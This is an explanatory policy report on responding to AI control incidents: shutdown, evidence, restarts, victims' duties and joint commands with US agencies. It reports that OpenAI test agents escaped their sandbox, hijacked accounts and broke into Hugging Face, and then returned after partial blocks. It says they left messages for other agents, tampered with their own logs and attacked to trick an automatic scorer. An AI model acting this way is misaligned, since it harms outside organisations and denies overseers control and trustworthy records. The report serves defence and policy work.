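Shutting everything down took longer than finding the cause. Within hours, OpenAI's responders had disabled 311 sections of the store that agents had used for messages. By 23 July, they had reported shutting down every workload that used the model family mainly responsible. On 29 July, they shut down another version they had missed.

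The two companies cooperated well once they knew. OpenAI contributed to Hugging Face's technical account of the attack and admitted Hugging Face to a programme that lets approved defenders use OpenAI's models for security work. Commercial models had refused to do such work during the investigation. Hugging Face's chief executive, Clément Delangue, wanted more, including $100 million worth of computing power for cyber defence and the release of the hack's details for others to study, according to ITPro's *Hugging Face CEO calls for ‘radical transparency’ in wake of OpenAI attack* (2026). Delangue also said there had been no malicious intent, though The Record's *OpenAI models behind breach of Hugging Face systems, companies say* noted that it was unclear whether Hugging Face would withdraw its complaint to law enforcement.

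### The first hours

Developers need to have most of what they will use in the first hours of an incident in place beforehand, and practices 1 to 4 of the October guidance from NIST, NSA and CISA cover this preparation. Under practice 1, which covers technical limits, developers should give each agent only the access its task requires, restrict the channels through which agents could coordinate or copy themselves, and build a way to stop them quickly. They should expect agents to find and exploit mistakes often. Practice 2 covers preparing staff, with criteria for judging severity, drills, outside auditors and a channel for victims to report incidents. Practice 3 covers detecting when an agent leaves its permitted area, and practice 4 covers protecting the monitors, since an agent that can interfere with them can hide what it is doing.

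Practices 5 and 6, which cover evidence and shutdown, apply once something has gone wrong. National Law Review's summary of them and OpenAI's experience suggest the following steps. Several people should work on them at the same time.

1. Put one person in charge, with the authority to stop any test or training run without asking the team that owns it. OpenAI now plans to set out who may pause activity, isolate systems, notify victims and approve a restart.
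2. Cut the affected agents off from the network and stop them. Freeze their machines where possible, because wiping a machine also wipes the evidence on it.
3. Pause similar agents, including those that run a different model but share a task or a service with the first group. On 19 July agents using another OpenAI model regained control of the software store with material that earlier agents had left there.
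4. Revoke every credential the agents obtained, as far as the developer controls it, and look for accounts, programs and hidden messages they left behind.
5. Switch off automatic deletion of logs, and record the exact versions of the model, its instructions and the software around it.
6. Telephone the victims, then send their responders a timeline and transcripts of what the agents did, even if both are incomplete.

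On 27 June the responders had enough information to stop the test but decided not to. OpenAI has since changed the default, and now expects teams called to a severe alert to pause the activity unless they can establish within 30 minutes that it is a false alarm. It is also working on a system that ends a test automatically when nobody answers the alert. According to The Vanguard USA, the October guidance goes a little further and calls for shutdown policies that also apply when a monitor fails or an agent tampers with it.

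These defaults will interrupt a lot of harmless research. Four people familiar with OpenAI's practices told Reuters that the company often runs several evaluations at once, and that staff sometimes struggle to keep up with the data. But a needless pause wastes some of a developer's time and computing power, whereas failing to pause can lead to a break-in at another organization. OpenAI estimates that its current monitoring would have alerted the security team more than a day before the agents breached Hugging Face, but the alert would have helped only if the person who received it had stopped the test.

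### Speed against evidence

A developer can often stop an agent without losing evidence, because cutting the network connection prevents most further harm to outsiders and leaves the machine intact for copying. The two goals conflict when an agent controls something dangerous, such as factory equipment, and cutting the power is the fastest way to stop it. In that case, the developer should cut the power even though evidence will be lost.

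Under Practice 5, developers should keep the model's weights, its intermediate versions, the test environment, the network logs and a record of the actions that controls blocked. That record may be the only evidence of what an agent was trying to do, but it is easy to overlook because blocked actions do no damage. Transcripts are just as important because investigators can't count on reproducing the incident. Participants in NIST's May workshop warned that an AI system may behave differently under similar conditions, according to ExecutiveGov.

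*The First 72 Hours After a Frontier-AI Incident* (Xiyue, 2026), an early-stage proposal for dividing the work between developers, independent experts and officials, sets the rule "preserve before interpreting" for the first six hours. The Hugging Face case supports this rule. On 21 July OpenAI said that its models had broken in to get the test's solutions. Two independent research groups, METR and Redwood Research, then studied about 1,300 agent transcripts and found that the agents already knew how to produce the answers. The agents had attacked mainly to learn how the automatic scorer worked, so that they could trick it into accepting answers they had not earned (Forlini, 2026, *OpenAI, independent firms publish reports on rogue AI attack on Hugging Face*). Nobody could have corrected OpenAI's first explanation if the company had kept only the records that fitted it.

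The same review found that the agents had run a large project to tamper with the logs of their own actions. Developers therefore need to store logs where agents cannot change them, and should compare them with the victim's logs. Practice 5 also calls for people to verify key facts and for models from a different family to cross-check them. Using a different family is sensible because a closely related model might share the faults under investigation.

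A developer should also avoid deleting the model. METR wants outside investigators to be able to run the models involved, read complete transcripts, interview staff and search the training data, according to The Decoder's *After Hugging Face incident, METR urges independent root-cause investigations*. OpenAI encrypted its research model and restricted access to it, which stopped people from using it but kept it available for study. However, OpenAI asked METR and Redwood to examine only 7 to 13 July, a narrower review than METR had proposed. This excluded the 27 June decision to let the test continue, which is where a review meant to improve incident response should have started.

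Keeping everything creates legal problems. National Law Review advises companies to reconcile the guidance with their deletion schedules and privacy duties before an incident. Transcripts from a hospital's AI tool, for example, could contain patients' details. The developer and the hospital should agree in advance on who may hold those records and for how long, and who may read them in an emergency.

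### Full shutdown or partial restriction

OpenAI's July test had no customers, so stopping it harmed nobody. A product that people rely on is harder to switch off. Suppose an ambulance service uses a model to transcribe and sort emergency calls, and agents running the same model start breaking into websites elsewhere. A full shutdown would end the break-ins but also take the tool away from dispatchers mid-shift.

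Shutting down an AI system is the last resort, and developers have less drastic options. *From Crisis to Control* (Neilon, 2024) describes several that researchers at the Institute for AI Policy and Strategy proposed: blocking particular users, limiting how often people can use the model, disabling certain features, and barring certain uses. Japan's AI Safety Institute warns that failing to grasp how far an incident reaches can lead to whole systems being suspended unnecessarily. Good logs help developers determine that reach, so they help keep services running as well as helping investigators afterwards.

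Partial restriction works when the developer knows the cause, such as a few abusive customers or one faulty feature. It is a poor choice against agents that search for ways around their limits. On 5 and 6 July OpenAI blocked the routes it knew about, but the agents were back on the internet by 8 July. If the cause is unknown, the developer should assume that the agents can get around a partial block.

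When a critical service depends on the model, the best compromise is usually to remove the model's ability to act. The developer would cut off its tools and web access for everyone at once, but let the ambulance service keep the transcription for a few hours while dispatchers switch to manual procedures. To do this, the developer needs a list of critical customers and their telephone numbers, drawn up beforehand. Customers have to prepare as well. In slides for NIST's workshop, Robert Saul (2026), who runs the incident response team for Amazon's cloud customers, advises customers to work out what they can isolate without breaking their operations, and the consequences of doing nothing. The Cloud Security Alliance, an industry group, recommends having a tested backup model or manual process ready.

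The developer can judge what its model is doing, but not how many minutes of delay an ambulance service can tolerate. Xiyue's proposal has experts diagnose the problem and accountable officials decide what burdens the public should bear. That division is right, but the proposal puts the officials' decisions 24 to 48 hours into the incident, when a cautious developer would already have switched the AI system off. The developer should call the affected services before the shutdown, or during it if the AI is endangering somebody.

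The table applies this reasoning to six situations.

| Situation | First action | Who decides | Before a restart |
|---|---|---|---|
| An agent misbehaves in an internal test | Stop the test and pause similar ones | The developer's incident lead | Senior leaders approve; an outside expert checks first if the agent reached another organisation |
| Particular customers misuse a public product | Block their accounts and limit how fast others can use the risky feature | The incident lead | Staff check that the same people cannot simply return |
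| One feature of a public product causes harm | Disable it for everyone and tell critical customers | The incident lead | Staff fix the feature and test it |
| Agents evade their limits, or nobody knows the cause, and no critical service uses the product | Shut the model down | The incident lead, who informs senior leaders at once | Senior leaders approve after an outside check |
| The same, but hospitals or emergency services use the product | Remove tools and web access; keep a basic service briefly for critical customers, then shut down | The developer with those services and the responsible public authority | The services and the authority agree, after an outside check |
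| The AI is endangering life | Stop it immediately and telephone whoever runs the affected equipment | Whoever is on duty | The responsible authority agrees, after an outside check |

### Who approves a restart

Practice 7 is meant to keep a developer from repeating the incident. Under it, the developer should rebuild from copies it has verified, repair or report the flaws the agent used, and confirm that the monitors and shutdown mechanisms work. The developer should then replay the incident to see whether the new controls would catch it, and record who decided to restart and what risk remains. If the incident happened during training, the recovery must not reinforce the bad behaviour or make it harder to detect next time. Senior leaders must be satisfied with the level of risk before work resumes.

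OpenAI's restart on 7 July suggests that replaying the incident is too weak a test on its own. The rebuilt store had blocked three early attempts to reach outside addresses on 6 July, so it would probably have blocked a replay of the June intrusion too, and OpenAI would have concluded that it was safe to resume. A better test would give people and other AI systems time to look for new ways out. Practice 1 recommends testing controls this way before first use, and a restart after an escape needs at least as much care.

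Approval by senior leaders has a similar weakness, because they can only weigh the risks they know about. On 7 July the leaders responsible for incident response had not heard about the message board. Their company also loses time and money while its models are idle. Xiyue argues that a developer should not certify its own account of an incident, and the same reasoning applies to its claim that the system is now safe. In-house approval is enough for a test that affected nobody outside the company. If agents broke into another organisation, the developer should tell the victim and have an independent expert examine the new controls before it restarts the system.

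A short review of whether the developer can now contain the model could come before the restart, with the full investigation afterwards. METR concedes that a full investigation could take weeks or months, which is too long for a hospital waiting to get a service back. The expert can check containment without explaining why the model misbehaved. OpenAI has also restored its own research work in stages since July, and has not automatically approved even lower-risk hacking tests.

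### What victims must do for themselves

In TechRadar, an executive at the security company Mitiga complains that the October guidance serves the laboratories and leaves out their victims. The agencies wrote it mainly for training and testing agents, which none of the organisations hit between July and October was doing at the time. In its press release, NSA (2026) urged every organisation that uses AI to adopt the practices, but an organisation can be attacked by AI without using it. The criticism is a little harsh, since the agencies do ask developers to listen to victims and share evidence with them, but the executive is right that victims need their own instructions.

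They should first keep logs for longer than the usual 90 days. The Straits Times' *OpenAI’s rogue agents probed Hugging Face for weaknesses* reports that in September an independent researcher, Jonas Wiedermann-Moeller, found that OpenAI's agents had hijacked two Hugging Face user accounts and probed the site on 13 May. OpenAI then notified Hugging Face privately, about four months after the event. Because OpenAI's review of old tests goes back to November 2025, a notice sent today could concern an incident from a year ago.

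A year is therefore a sensible minimum for keeping the most useful records: logins, changes to permissions, administrators' commands and outgoing connections. Organisations that cannot afford to store everything can delete bulkier data sooner. Organisations should keep the logs on a separate system, where an intruder with administrator access cannot edit them. The SANS Institute, which trains security staff, asks organisations whether they could prove that nobody had altered their files, or could only say that they had found no evidence of tampering. Late in an investigation, the answer can determine whether a hospital has to rebuild its systems.

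Victims also have to clean up after the agent. TechRadar's contributor advises them to cancel the access it gained and to search for anything it left, such as newly connected applications, published software packages or notes for other agents. They should check the agent's own account of its actions against the developer's transcript, which records the commands it sent, and their own logs, which record what those commands did.

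The SANS Institute suggests that an incident plan should specify whom to call if a supplier's internal test breaches the organisation, what to request from the supplier and what the organisation owes its own customers. The request should include copies of any stolen files and the agent's transcript. Someone also has to be available to act on an alert. After the weekend break-in at Hugging Face, the company changed its system so that a serious alert reaches a responder within minutes, any day of the week.

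Hugging Face also advises organisations to have a capable AI model ready to run on their own machines, in case commercial models refuse to analyse the attack. Running the model locally keeps stolen credentials and other sensitive evidence in-house. An AI company can do this far more easily than a clinic or a town council. A national cyber agency could run such a model for clinics and councils, provided it had decided beforehand who may use it and how they would send it evidence securely.

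## Setting up a joint command with public agencies

OpenAI and Hugging Face worked out what happened in the July break-in through direct contact between their technical teams. Direct contact gets harder with every organisation an agent reaches. If 40 victims each have to deal separately with the developer, the FBI and CISA, they hold 120 conversations, and no victim can see what the others have learned. Emergency services avoid this with a joint command, in which the organisations involved agree on what to do next and who will do it. AI developers have no standard equivalent, so a developer and an agency that want to run a response together have to borrow a structure from elsewhere. *Key Practices for Incident Readiness and Response* (NIST, NSA and CISA, 2026) places both coordinating with victims and notifying the government in "Report", the last of its five stages, and no stage covers running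 a joint response.

### How the Incident Command System works

California's fire services began developing the Incident Command System after the wildfires of 1970, when crews from different agencies had no common chain of command and used different words for the same equipment. The Federal Emergency Management Agency sets out the modern version in its *National Incident Management System*, whose third edition appeared in 2017. State and local governments must adopt that system to receive federal preparedness grants, so a fire chief in Ohio and a health official in Texas know the same job titles, but AI companies are not required to learn them.

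The system divides the work into five functions:

- Command sets the objectives and answers for the result. Officers for public information, safety and liaison with outside organisations report to it directly.
- Operations carries out the work. In an AI incident this would mean stopping the agents, closing the flaws they used and keeping essential services running.
- Planning tracks the situation and writes the plan for the next work period.
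- Logistics finds people, equipment, rooms and secure communications.
- Finance and administration records hours, costs, contracts and claims.

In a small incident, one commander performs all five functions. As the incident grows, the commander hands functions to section chiefs, and takes them back as it shrinks. Each person reports to only one supervisor, which would help an engineer who is getting calls from six agencies.

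When several organisations are responsible for the same incident, they can form a unified command instead of choosing a single commander. Its members agree on one set of objectives and put one operations chief in charge of carrying them out. Each member keeps its own legal authority, so a unified command can order a developer to do only what the developer has agreed to or the law already requires.

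Command writes new objectives for each operational period, FEMA's term for a work period, which usually lasts 12 to 24 hours. That is too long for the start of an AI incident, given that the July agents went from one Hugging Face machine to several clusters in under 13 hours. FEMA lets the commander choose the length, and two to four hours would be more sensible until the agents have stopped. Somebody should be able to check whether each objective has been met. "By 14:00 the developer confirms in writing that it has stopped every agent running the affected model, and each victim has blocked the network addresses on the list" is a better objective than "Contain the agent", because at 14:00 the planning staff can see who has not replied.

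### A worked example with 40 victims

FEMA's current guideline is one supervisor for every five subordinates, though the ratio can change to suit the work. Its earlier doctrine allowed three to seven, which is still a useful limit. Suppose AI agents have broken into 40 organisations through the same piece of software, and the operations section has to follow the repairs at every one. At five organisations per supervisor, it needs eight supervisors. That is too many to report to one operations chief, so the chief appoints two branch directors with four supervisors each. One branch could take hospitals and utilities and the other everyone else, if that divides the organisations roughly evenly.

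This takes 11 people including the chief, or 22 if the section works day and night in 12-hour shifts. If each supervisor took seven organisations, the section would need six supervisors instead of eight and no branches, but it would have room for only two more victims. The commander should expect more than two, because some organisations will not yet know that an agent has broken in.

The chart doesn't shorten the wait for the developer's log analysts. If an analyst needs three hours to trace what the agents did at one organisation, 40 organisations take 120 hours of work, or 15 hours for a team of eight. The planning section therefore has to decide whose logs the analysts read first, or they will probably start with whoever complains most.

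### Four places for a developer

A developer could fit into this structure in four ways. The title "liaison officer" can mislead newcomers, because FEMA uses it for a member of the commander's staff who deals with everyone from outside organisations. The person an outside organisation sends is called a representative. A developer will usually send a representative, although it could lend someone to serve as liaison officer if most of the outside organisations were technology companies.

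| Place | What the developer may decide | What it sees | For | Against |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Adviser | Nothing beyond its own systems | Whatever the commander's staff show it | Quick to arrange, and keeps an interested party out of decisions | Officials may not know what to ask |
| Liaison | As a representative, what the company will contribute; as liaison officer, how outside organisations take part | The shared plan and general briefings | Officials have one contact who can commit the company | Questions pile up on one person, who may not understand the model |
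| Head of a technical unit | How to stop and trace the AI, within the objectives | The plan, plus victims' technical evidence | The people who can read the logs direct the reading | Officials and victims depend on the company whose AI caused the harm |
| Member of unified command | The objectives and priorities, jointly with the other members | Nearly everything the command sees | The company's leaders can agree to a shutdown on the spot | The company could soften objectives or public statements to protect itself |

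For most incidents, the best arrangement combines two of these. The developer sends a representative with authority to commit the company, and also leads a technical unit with a government engineer as deputy. The deputy should be able to read the same logs as the developer and report separately to the operations chief. If the agency has nobody who can do that, it should bring in an independent expert, because a deputy who can't follow the analysis can't check it.

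A seat in the unified command is harder to justify for an AI developer. FEMA intends those seats for organisations with legal or functional responsibility for the incident. BP had a part in the command after the Deepwater Horizon oil spill, but oil-pollution law gave it clean-up duties, and no US law yet gives an AI developer equivalent duties. A hospital whose equipment is in danger has a better claim to a seat. Including the developer makes sense when the command cannot set a realistic objective without it, for example when deciding when to switch off a model that ambulance dispatchers rely on. Even then, the developer should leave the room when the others discuss the criminal investigation, the cause of the incident or permission to restart.

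### The federal plan for major cyber incidents

The Incident Command System works best at a physical scene with a local commander. The US government has a separate plan for large cyber incidents, which President Obama set out in Presidential Policy Directive 41 in July 2016. It covers "significant" incidents, meaning those likely to do demonstrable harm to national security, the economy, public health and safety or similar interests. The directive divides the federal response among three lead agencies. The Justice Department, mainly through the FBI, investigates and pursues those responsible. The Department of Homeland Security (DHS), now through CISA, helps victims protect and restore their systems. The Office of the Director of National Intelligence provides intelligence. The victim runs its own response alongside them.

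For a significant incident, these agencies can form a Cyber Unified Coordination Group with the agency that oversees the affected sector. They can also invite companies to join, as they did in 2021 after attackers broke into Microsoft email servers. Despite its name, the group is much weaker than a unified command, because every agency keeps control of its own people and the group cannot overrule any agency.

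The plan has two problems when applied to an incident caused by an AI agent. The first is scope, since the directive covers events that threaten computers, networks, the information on them or the infrastructure they control. The Medicare breach was such an event, though far too small to count as significant. An agent that sent thousands of convincing false reports to police forces might fall outside that scope, even if it tied up every detective in a state.

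The second is that the plan separates catching the culprit from helping the victim, and a developer is part of both efforts. In July, OpenAI was the source of the Hugging Face intrusion, a victim of the same agents, and the holder of the best record of what they had done. A developer's lawyers will want to know whether the logs it gives CISA will soon reach the FBI. The agencies should answer that before an incident, because a cautious lawyer without an answer will withhold the logs.

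The *National Cyber Incident Response Plan* of December 2016 turns the directive into working arrangements, but it has been unsettled for two years. CISA published a draft update in December 2024, and in March 2025 President Trump ordered a review of national preparedness and response policy. Later that year the Office of the Director of National Intelligence announced plans to wind down the centre that coordinated its part of the plan. Neither the directive nor the plan is a statute, so a president can change both quickly. An agreement between a developer and an agency should therefore name the roles (who investigates, who helps victims, who supplies intelligence) and the office that currently fills each one, rather than only cite the 2016 documents.

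### CISA's AI playbook and its new councils

CISA's *AI Cybersecurity Collaboration Playbook* of January 2025 is the closest thing to an AI supplement to this plan. It came from the Joint Cyber Defense Collaborative, a CISA programme for planning and responding to cyber threats with companies. The playbook has checklists of what companies should report to CISA about attacks on AI systems or weaknesses in them, and explains how CISA may analyse and share the information. Participation is voluntary. The playbook deals with AI mainly as something that attackers target or exploit, and it predates the official category of control incidents by almost two years. It explains how developers can send information to CISA but doesn't specify whose instructions they should follow afterwards.

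The Collaborative is still active. In September 2026 one of its officials said it was assessing whether infrastructure operators could isolate and recover their systems, according to MeriTalk's *CISA Preps CI Fortify Recovery Guidance, Urges Testing*. The project asks operators to prepare for losing the internet, telephones, cloud services and outside suppliers. Anyone planning a joint command should prepare for the same losses, because a command that meets only by video call or depends on the developer's own AI tools could stop working during the incident it is meant to manage.

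CISA is also rebuilding the government's formal contacts with industry. From 2006 these ran through the Critical Infrastructure Partnership Advisory Council (CIPAC), which brought officials together with the companies that run power, water, hospitals and other essential services. DHS abruptly closed it in March 2025. Industry representatives cited by Smart Cities Dive said that, without the council's protections, their sectors no longer raised some sensitive issues with the government. On 1 July 2026, DHS established a replacement, the Alliance of National Councils for Homeland Operational Resilience – Critical Infrastructure (ANCHOR-CI). CISA was still setting it up in September, according to *CISA is on the verge of filling hundreds of critical vacancies* (Geller, 2026).

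Under ANCHOR-CI, CISA can create councils for individual infrastructure sectors, for threats that cross sectors, for industries that span several sectors and for regions. CISA approves the members. The arrangement lasts two years, and DHS can renew it indefinitely. *ANCHOR-CI could fix 20 years of broken government-industry collaboration*, a CyberScoop article by a former CISA employee, suggests AI threats as a subject for a cross-sector council. Such a council would be a natural place for AI developers to meet the hospitals and utilities whose systems their agents might one day break into.

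The legal basis is section 871 of the Homeland Security Act, which lets DHS exempt an advisory committee from the Federal Advisory Committee Act so that it can meet in private. The Federal Advisory Committee Act requires most outside groups that advise the US government to give public notice of their meetings and keep public records. DHS's *Critical Infrastructure Partnership Advisory Council Charter* (2023) had already used section 871 to exempt the previous council, although CyberScoop's *DHS to unveil replacement council for critical infrastructure cybersecurity* presents the exemption as a difference between that council and its replacement. The former CISA employee points out that journalists and competitors can still request an exempt committee's records under the Freedom of Information Act.

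The new body lacks the old one's protection from liability. Health-ISAC's *DHS Revives Critical Infrastructure Threat Sharing, Without the Legal Shield Industry Wants* explains that executives had relied on that protection to discuss incidents as a group without antitrust or regulatory exposure. In CyberScoop's *Sources*, a former DHS official says the Cybersecurity Information Sharing Act of 2015 does not replace it, because the act covers only conversations between one company and the government. That reading seems too narrow, since the act also exempts companies from antitrust law when they exchange threat information with each other. But a joint command would also have to discuss matters the act does not cover, such as which hospital loses its software first.

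ANCHOR-CI's councils exist to review threats and make recommendations. They could write the plan for a joint command and decide its membership, but running one is outside their job.

### Which voluntary body could host a command

An organization hosting a joint command would need somebody on duty at all hours, access to both developers and victims, legal protection for competitors that talk to each other, and a connection to officials who can use public powers. No existing voluntary body has all four.

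The Frontier Model Forum has the best access to developers. In March 2025 its member companies signed an agreement to share information about flaws in AI models, threats to them, and capabilities that could cause large-scale harm. The companies may use what they receive only for listed safety and security purposes. These include "incident response", but the Forum defines that as improving response plans in advance. The agreement does not create a command or require members to help each other, and it does not include the government, although the Forum is exploring that. It is useful because its legal and technical arrangements already let six competitors exchange sensitive information without breaking antitrust law.

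CSET, a Georgetown University research centre on security and technology, has suggested that the Forum act as a point of contact for national security agencies. This modest step would be useful because an official who suspects that an AI agent is behind an intrusion may not know whose agent it is. Hugging Face did not know for four days. A duty desk at the Forum could ask all six members at once, but it would not reach developers outside the Forum, including the Chinese companies behind many of the models that anyone can download.

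In May 2026, infrastructure companies launched the Alliance for Critical Infrastructure. Its main aim is to change how the country plans for a major cyber crisis, according to *New cybersecurity industry coalition aims to lead US critical infrastructure protection* (Geller, 2026). The alliance could speak for many potential victims. But a former CISA official warned in CyberMaterial that without federal oversight, such groups lack access to government intelligence and antitrust immunity.

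Google, OpenAI and Anthropic plan a Standards Authority for Frontier AI. Stan (2026), in *Google, OpenAI, Anthropic plan a Standards Authority for Frontier AI*, says it is modelled on FINRA, the body through which US stockbrokers regulate themselves. ETV Bharat's *Google, OpenAI And Anthropic May Launch AI Safety Body By Early 2027* (2026) reported that it would set safety benchmarks, support pre-release testing and operate independently of government. Setting benchmarks and supporting tests are routine work rather than emergency response. A standards body would also be an awkward choice to command an incident response, because it would be dealing with failures of its own standards. Meta's chief executive, Mark Zuckerberg, rejects industry-wide coordination on safety standards, so the authority might not cover every large developer.

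The White House's Super Intelligence Force has the political weight that these bodies lack. *AI Czar Calls New Task Force the 'Cop on the Beat'* (MeriTalk, 2026) reports that its head, Jay Clayton, who is also director of national intelligence, says a central priority is settling how companies report incidents and how industry and government respond to them. Clayton said the task force told Anthropic, after its model filed the visa applications, to help the affected organisations and patch their systems. This puts the burden on the right company, but a developer has no right to enter a victim's computers, and few victims would want its engineers there without conditions, which somebody has to write.

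The task force is badly placed to host the command. None of its four leaders runs an emergency agency. One of them, Andrew Ferguson, chairs the Federal Trade Commission, according to Hindustan Times' *After White House accord, Trump announces formation of Super Intelligence Force*. Lawyers for Anthropic and OpenAI would hesitate to let an engineer speak freely in a group led partly by the head of an agency that has subpoenaed both companies.

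That leaves CISA as the least bad host. It is already responsible for helping victims, and it can use the Collaborative for day-to-day work, an ANCHOR-CI council for planning and the Forum for reaching developers. CSET also proposes that DHS, CISA's parent department, lead preparations for AI emergencies, because an emergency that begins with a model may spread across several kinds of infrastructure and DHS already coordinates the agencies responsible for them. It adds that these agencies need more AI expertise. CISA's shortage extends beyond AI experts, and in September it was preparing to hire about 250 people to rebuild its core teams. Until they are in place, a developer should treat CISA as a coordinator that may be slow to answer, and should arrange direct contacts with the states and services that depend on the developer's products.

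NIST could help on the technical side. MeriTalk reported that it plans a community of interest on AI incidents and a task group on containing agents. Participants at NIST's May workshop asked for clear responsibilities across vendors and their partners. Both groups will produce guidance and contacts, which a joint command needs, but neither will take calls around the clock.

### Response groups assigned in advance

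Other proposals design the response teams first and leave the choice of host until later. *Macro-Prudential AI Governance* (Mehta, 2026) borrows from banking regulation, where regulators since the 2008 crisis have watched for risks building up across many banks at once. A developer, tester or outside researcher who found a dangerous capability or a security breach would report it to a government coordinator. The coordinator would judge its severity and pass it to one of four standing groups, covering cyber threats, biological and chemical threats, loss of control, and theft or sabotage of models. Each group would follow agreed playbooks for steps such as isolating a network or revoking access, and would take extreme cases to the National Security Council.

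Mehta's scheme is attractive because it puts someone in charge before an incident happens. Under the federal cyber plan, officials must first decide whether an incident is significant and then whether to form a group. Mehta's scheme also covers the systems that developers use internally, where the Medicare and Hugging Face breaches began.

One of the coordinator's tools for judging severity is a score for how much damage a misaligned model could do:

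ECAR = C × A × R

C is the computing power used to train the model. A is how autonomously it can act, and R is how many other systems and users it can affect, each on a scale from 0 to 1. Suppose two models have the same training and an autonomy of 0.9, but one runs in a closed test with a reach of 0.01 and the other is a widely used product with a reach of 0.5. The first scores a fiftieth of the second. Mehta recognizes the danger in this and adds a minimum value for R, plus a new calculation whenever a model's reach changes. But the July agents had almost no reach on paper until they escaped, and nobody who could have recalculated the score knew about the escape. A sensible coordinator would score a model in a closed test as if it might escape.

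Mehta wants the groups to be independent of the company that files the report. Staff from AI companies could rotate through them but would step aside when their own employer was involved. This is a good rule for judging whether a developer's account is true and whether its system can restart. It should not apply to containment, because outsiders would be learning an unfamiliar system while its agents were still running. During containment, the technical unit described above could work for the standing group, which could then finish the assessment without the developer.

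The scheme is a voluntary pilot. The two proposed coordinators are the Commerce Department's export-control bureau and its AI standards centre, and Mehta concedes that neither has the power to make companies report. The paper describes exercises to test the design but no real incident that such a group has handled.

### China's state-led system

In China, AI has to fit into a state emergency system. *Frontier Safety Policies for AI Emergency Preparedness in China* (Zhang, Kodama and colleagues, 2026) reports that the national emergency plan of February 2025 lists AI security, alongside earthquakes and infectious diseases, among the dangers that need monitoring and prevention. The Emergency Response Law divides the work into four phases: prevention and preparation, monitoring for early signs, response and rescue, and rebuilding. Local governments normally take charge first, and a higher level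 of government takes over when they can't handle the emergency.

In September 2025 TC260, a Chinese national standards committee, applied the four phases to generative AI. Its guidelines sort incidents into ten categories and four levels of severity. AI service providers are supposed to invest in preparation, monitor continuously, act quickly and assess their own response afterwards. A Chinese developer therefore has its own tasks within a state structure and, in principle, already knows who outranks whom.

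That clarity is the system's main advantage over the American arrangements, where a developer may hear from four federal bodies and a governor within hours. The four severity levels are also useful, since US agencies have yet to agree on a common scale for control incidents. But Zhang and colleagues find that China's current AI rules mostly address harmful content and ordinary security problems, and that its preparations for an AI catastrophe remain underdeveloped. They recommend that regulators require developers to test for dangerous capabilities and commit in advance to safety measures. Their paper concentrates on prevention, so it offers little evidence of how well a Chinese developer and a local government would work together during an emergency.

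Even in a clear hierarchy, an official with full legal power needs the developer to say which AI agents are running and where. A company may be slow to report bad news to officials where there is little independent scrutiny. American agencies could copy the severity levels and the rule for escalating emergencies without copying the rest of the system.

### The minimum written agreement

In the US, then, a developer and the agencies it may have to work with should write down their own terms. The agreement can be short. The table gives a version for one developer, one state and the essential services there that use the developer's products, with CISA as the federal partner.

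| Subject | Minimum term |
|---|---|
| Who joins | The developer, the state emergency management agency, CISA and the listed services. Each names a post that somebody staffs day and night, a deputy and a way to reach both without the internet. Other victims and cloud providers can join during an incident by accepting these terms in writing. |
| Final say | The developer decides how to stop its AI, each service decides about its own equipment, and public authorities decide about warnings and emergency powers. The agreement names a lead agency for each type of incident, which settles disputes over shared priorities. |
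| Data access | The technical unit receives the logs, transcripts and network addresses it needs. The command receives summaries. Every transfer leaves a record. |
| Confidentiality | Members use shared information only for the response and the safety review. They mark trade secrets and patient data. Nothing here limits a warning to people in danger or a report the law requires. |
| Antitrust | Competitors may discuss the incident, the flaw and ways to stop the harm. They may not discuss prices, customers or release plans. A lawyer attends or reviews a record of the discussion. |
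| Costs | Each member pays its own staff. The developer pays at once for agreed emergency work at a victim's site, without admitting fault. The finance section keeps the records for later claims. |
| Exit | A member may leave with 90 days' notice. During an incident it may leave only after handing over its tasks, and its duties to keep evidence and protect shared data continue. |

Who has the final say over shutting down and restarting a model will take the longest to negotiate. Developers will resist letting officials switch off a commercial product, and officials will resist leaving public safety to a company. Separate rules for short pauses, longer shutdowns and restarts could satisfy both. The lead agency could require a pause of up to four hours after checking with any service that depends on the model. A longer shutdown would need the developer's consent or a lawful order. Restarting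 would always need the lead agency's agreement, because a mistaken restart could let the AI agents out again.

The confidentiality clause should state its limits, because the members cannot promise that a court, the FBI or a records requester will never obtain what they share. Engineers will say more if they know who will receive the information, so the members can agree on who routinely gets copies. They can also agree that CISA will tell the developer when it passes technical evidence to investigators, unless the law or the investigation prevents it.

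Sharing a list of malicious network addresses carries little antitrust risk. An agreement among competitors to withdraw their products at the same time carries more, even if they have a good reason, and an official's request doesn't automatically protect them. Each developer should therefore make and record its own decision to shut down, or act on a lawful order. DHS and DOJ (2024) give examples of what companies may share under the 2015 information-sharing act. However, *Industry groups urge Congress to renew cyber threat-sharing law through defense authorization* (DiMolfetta, 2026) reports that a temporary extension keeps the act's liability protections only until 11 December 2026. Banks, utilities and other industries want Congress to extend them to 2035. The agreement should specify what members will stop sharing if the protections lapse, so they don't have to decide during an incident.

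A more durable precedent for handling the antitrust problem dates from 2020, when FEMA used the Defense Production Act to set up a voluntary agreement for competing companies to coordinate the supply of medical equipment for the pandemic. Companies that acted within the agreement had a defence against antitrust claims, and in return the government supervised their meetings. A similar agreement for AI incidents would take months to approve and would depend on the act being in force, so officials would have to start well before they needed it.

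The cost clause matters most to the smallest members. A clinic that urgently needs forensic specialists cannot wait for a court to decide who was at fault. If the developer pays promptly and keeps the right to dispute fault later, the clinic can start work that day. The rules for leaving the command need equal care, because a developer under investigation may want to leave just when the other members need its logs.

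## How private companies have fared inside public emergency commands

No AI developer is publicly known to have worked inside a joint command, so the best evidence of how one would fare comes from other industries. The closest case is BP's response to the Deepwater Horizon oil spill. On 20 April 2010 an explosion on the drilling rig in the Gulf of Mexico killed 11 workers, and oil began to pour from BP's well on the seabed. BP spent the next three months trying to stop the leak as part of a command led by the US Coast Guard. Like a developer whose AI agents have escaped, BP was responsible for the source of the harm, had the equipment to reach it and knew more about it than the government did. But BP had a legal place in the command, which no AI developer has.

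### How the law brings in an oil company

The US responds to oil spills under the National Contingency Plan, a set of federal regulations. The plan dates from 1968, after the tanker Torrey Canyon spilled 37 million gallons off England. Congress had it expanded through the Oil Pollution Act of 1990, after the Exxon Valdez spill in Alaska. *Decision-Making Within the Unified Command* covers the rules and what became of them during the 2010 Deepwater Horizon spill. It is a staff draft from the National Commission on the BP Deepwater Horizon Oil Spill and Offshore Drilling, which President Obama set up to investigate the spill. The draft relies partly on confidential interviews and does not necessarily reflect the commissioners' views.

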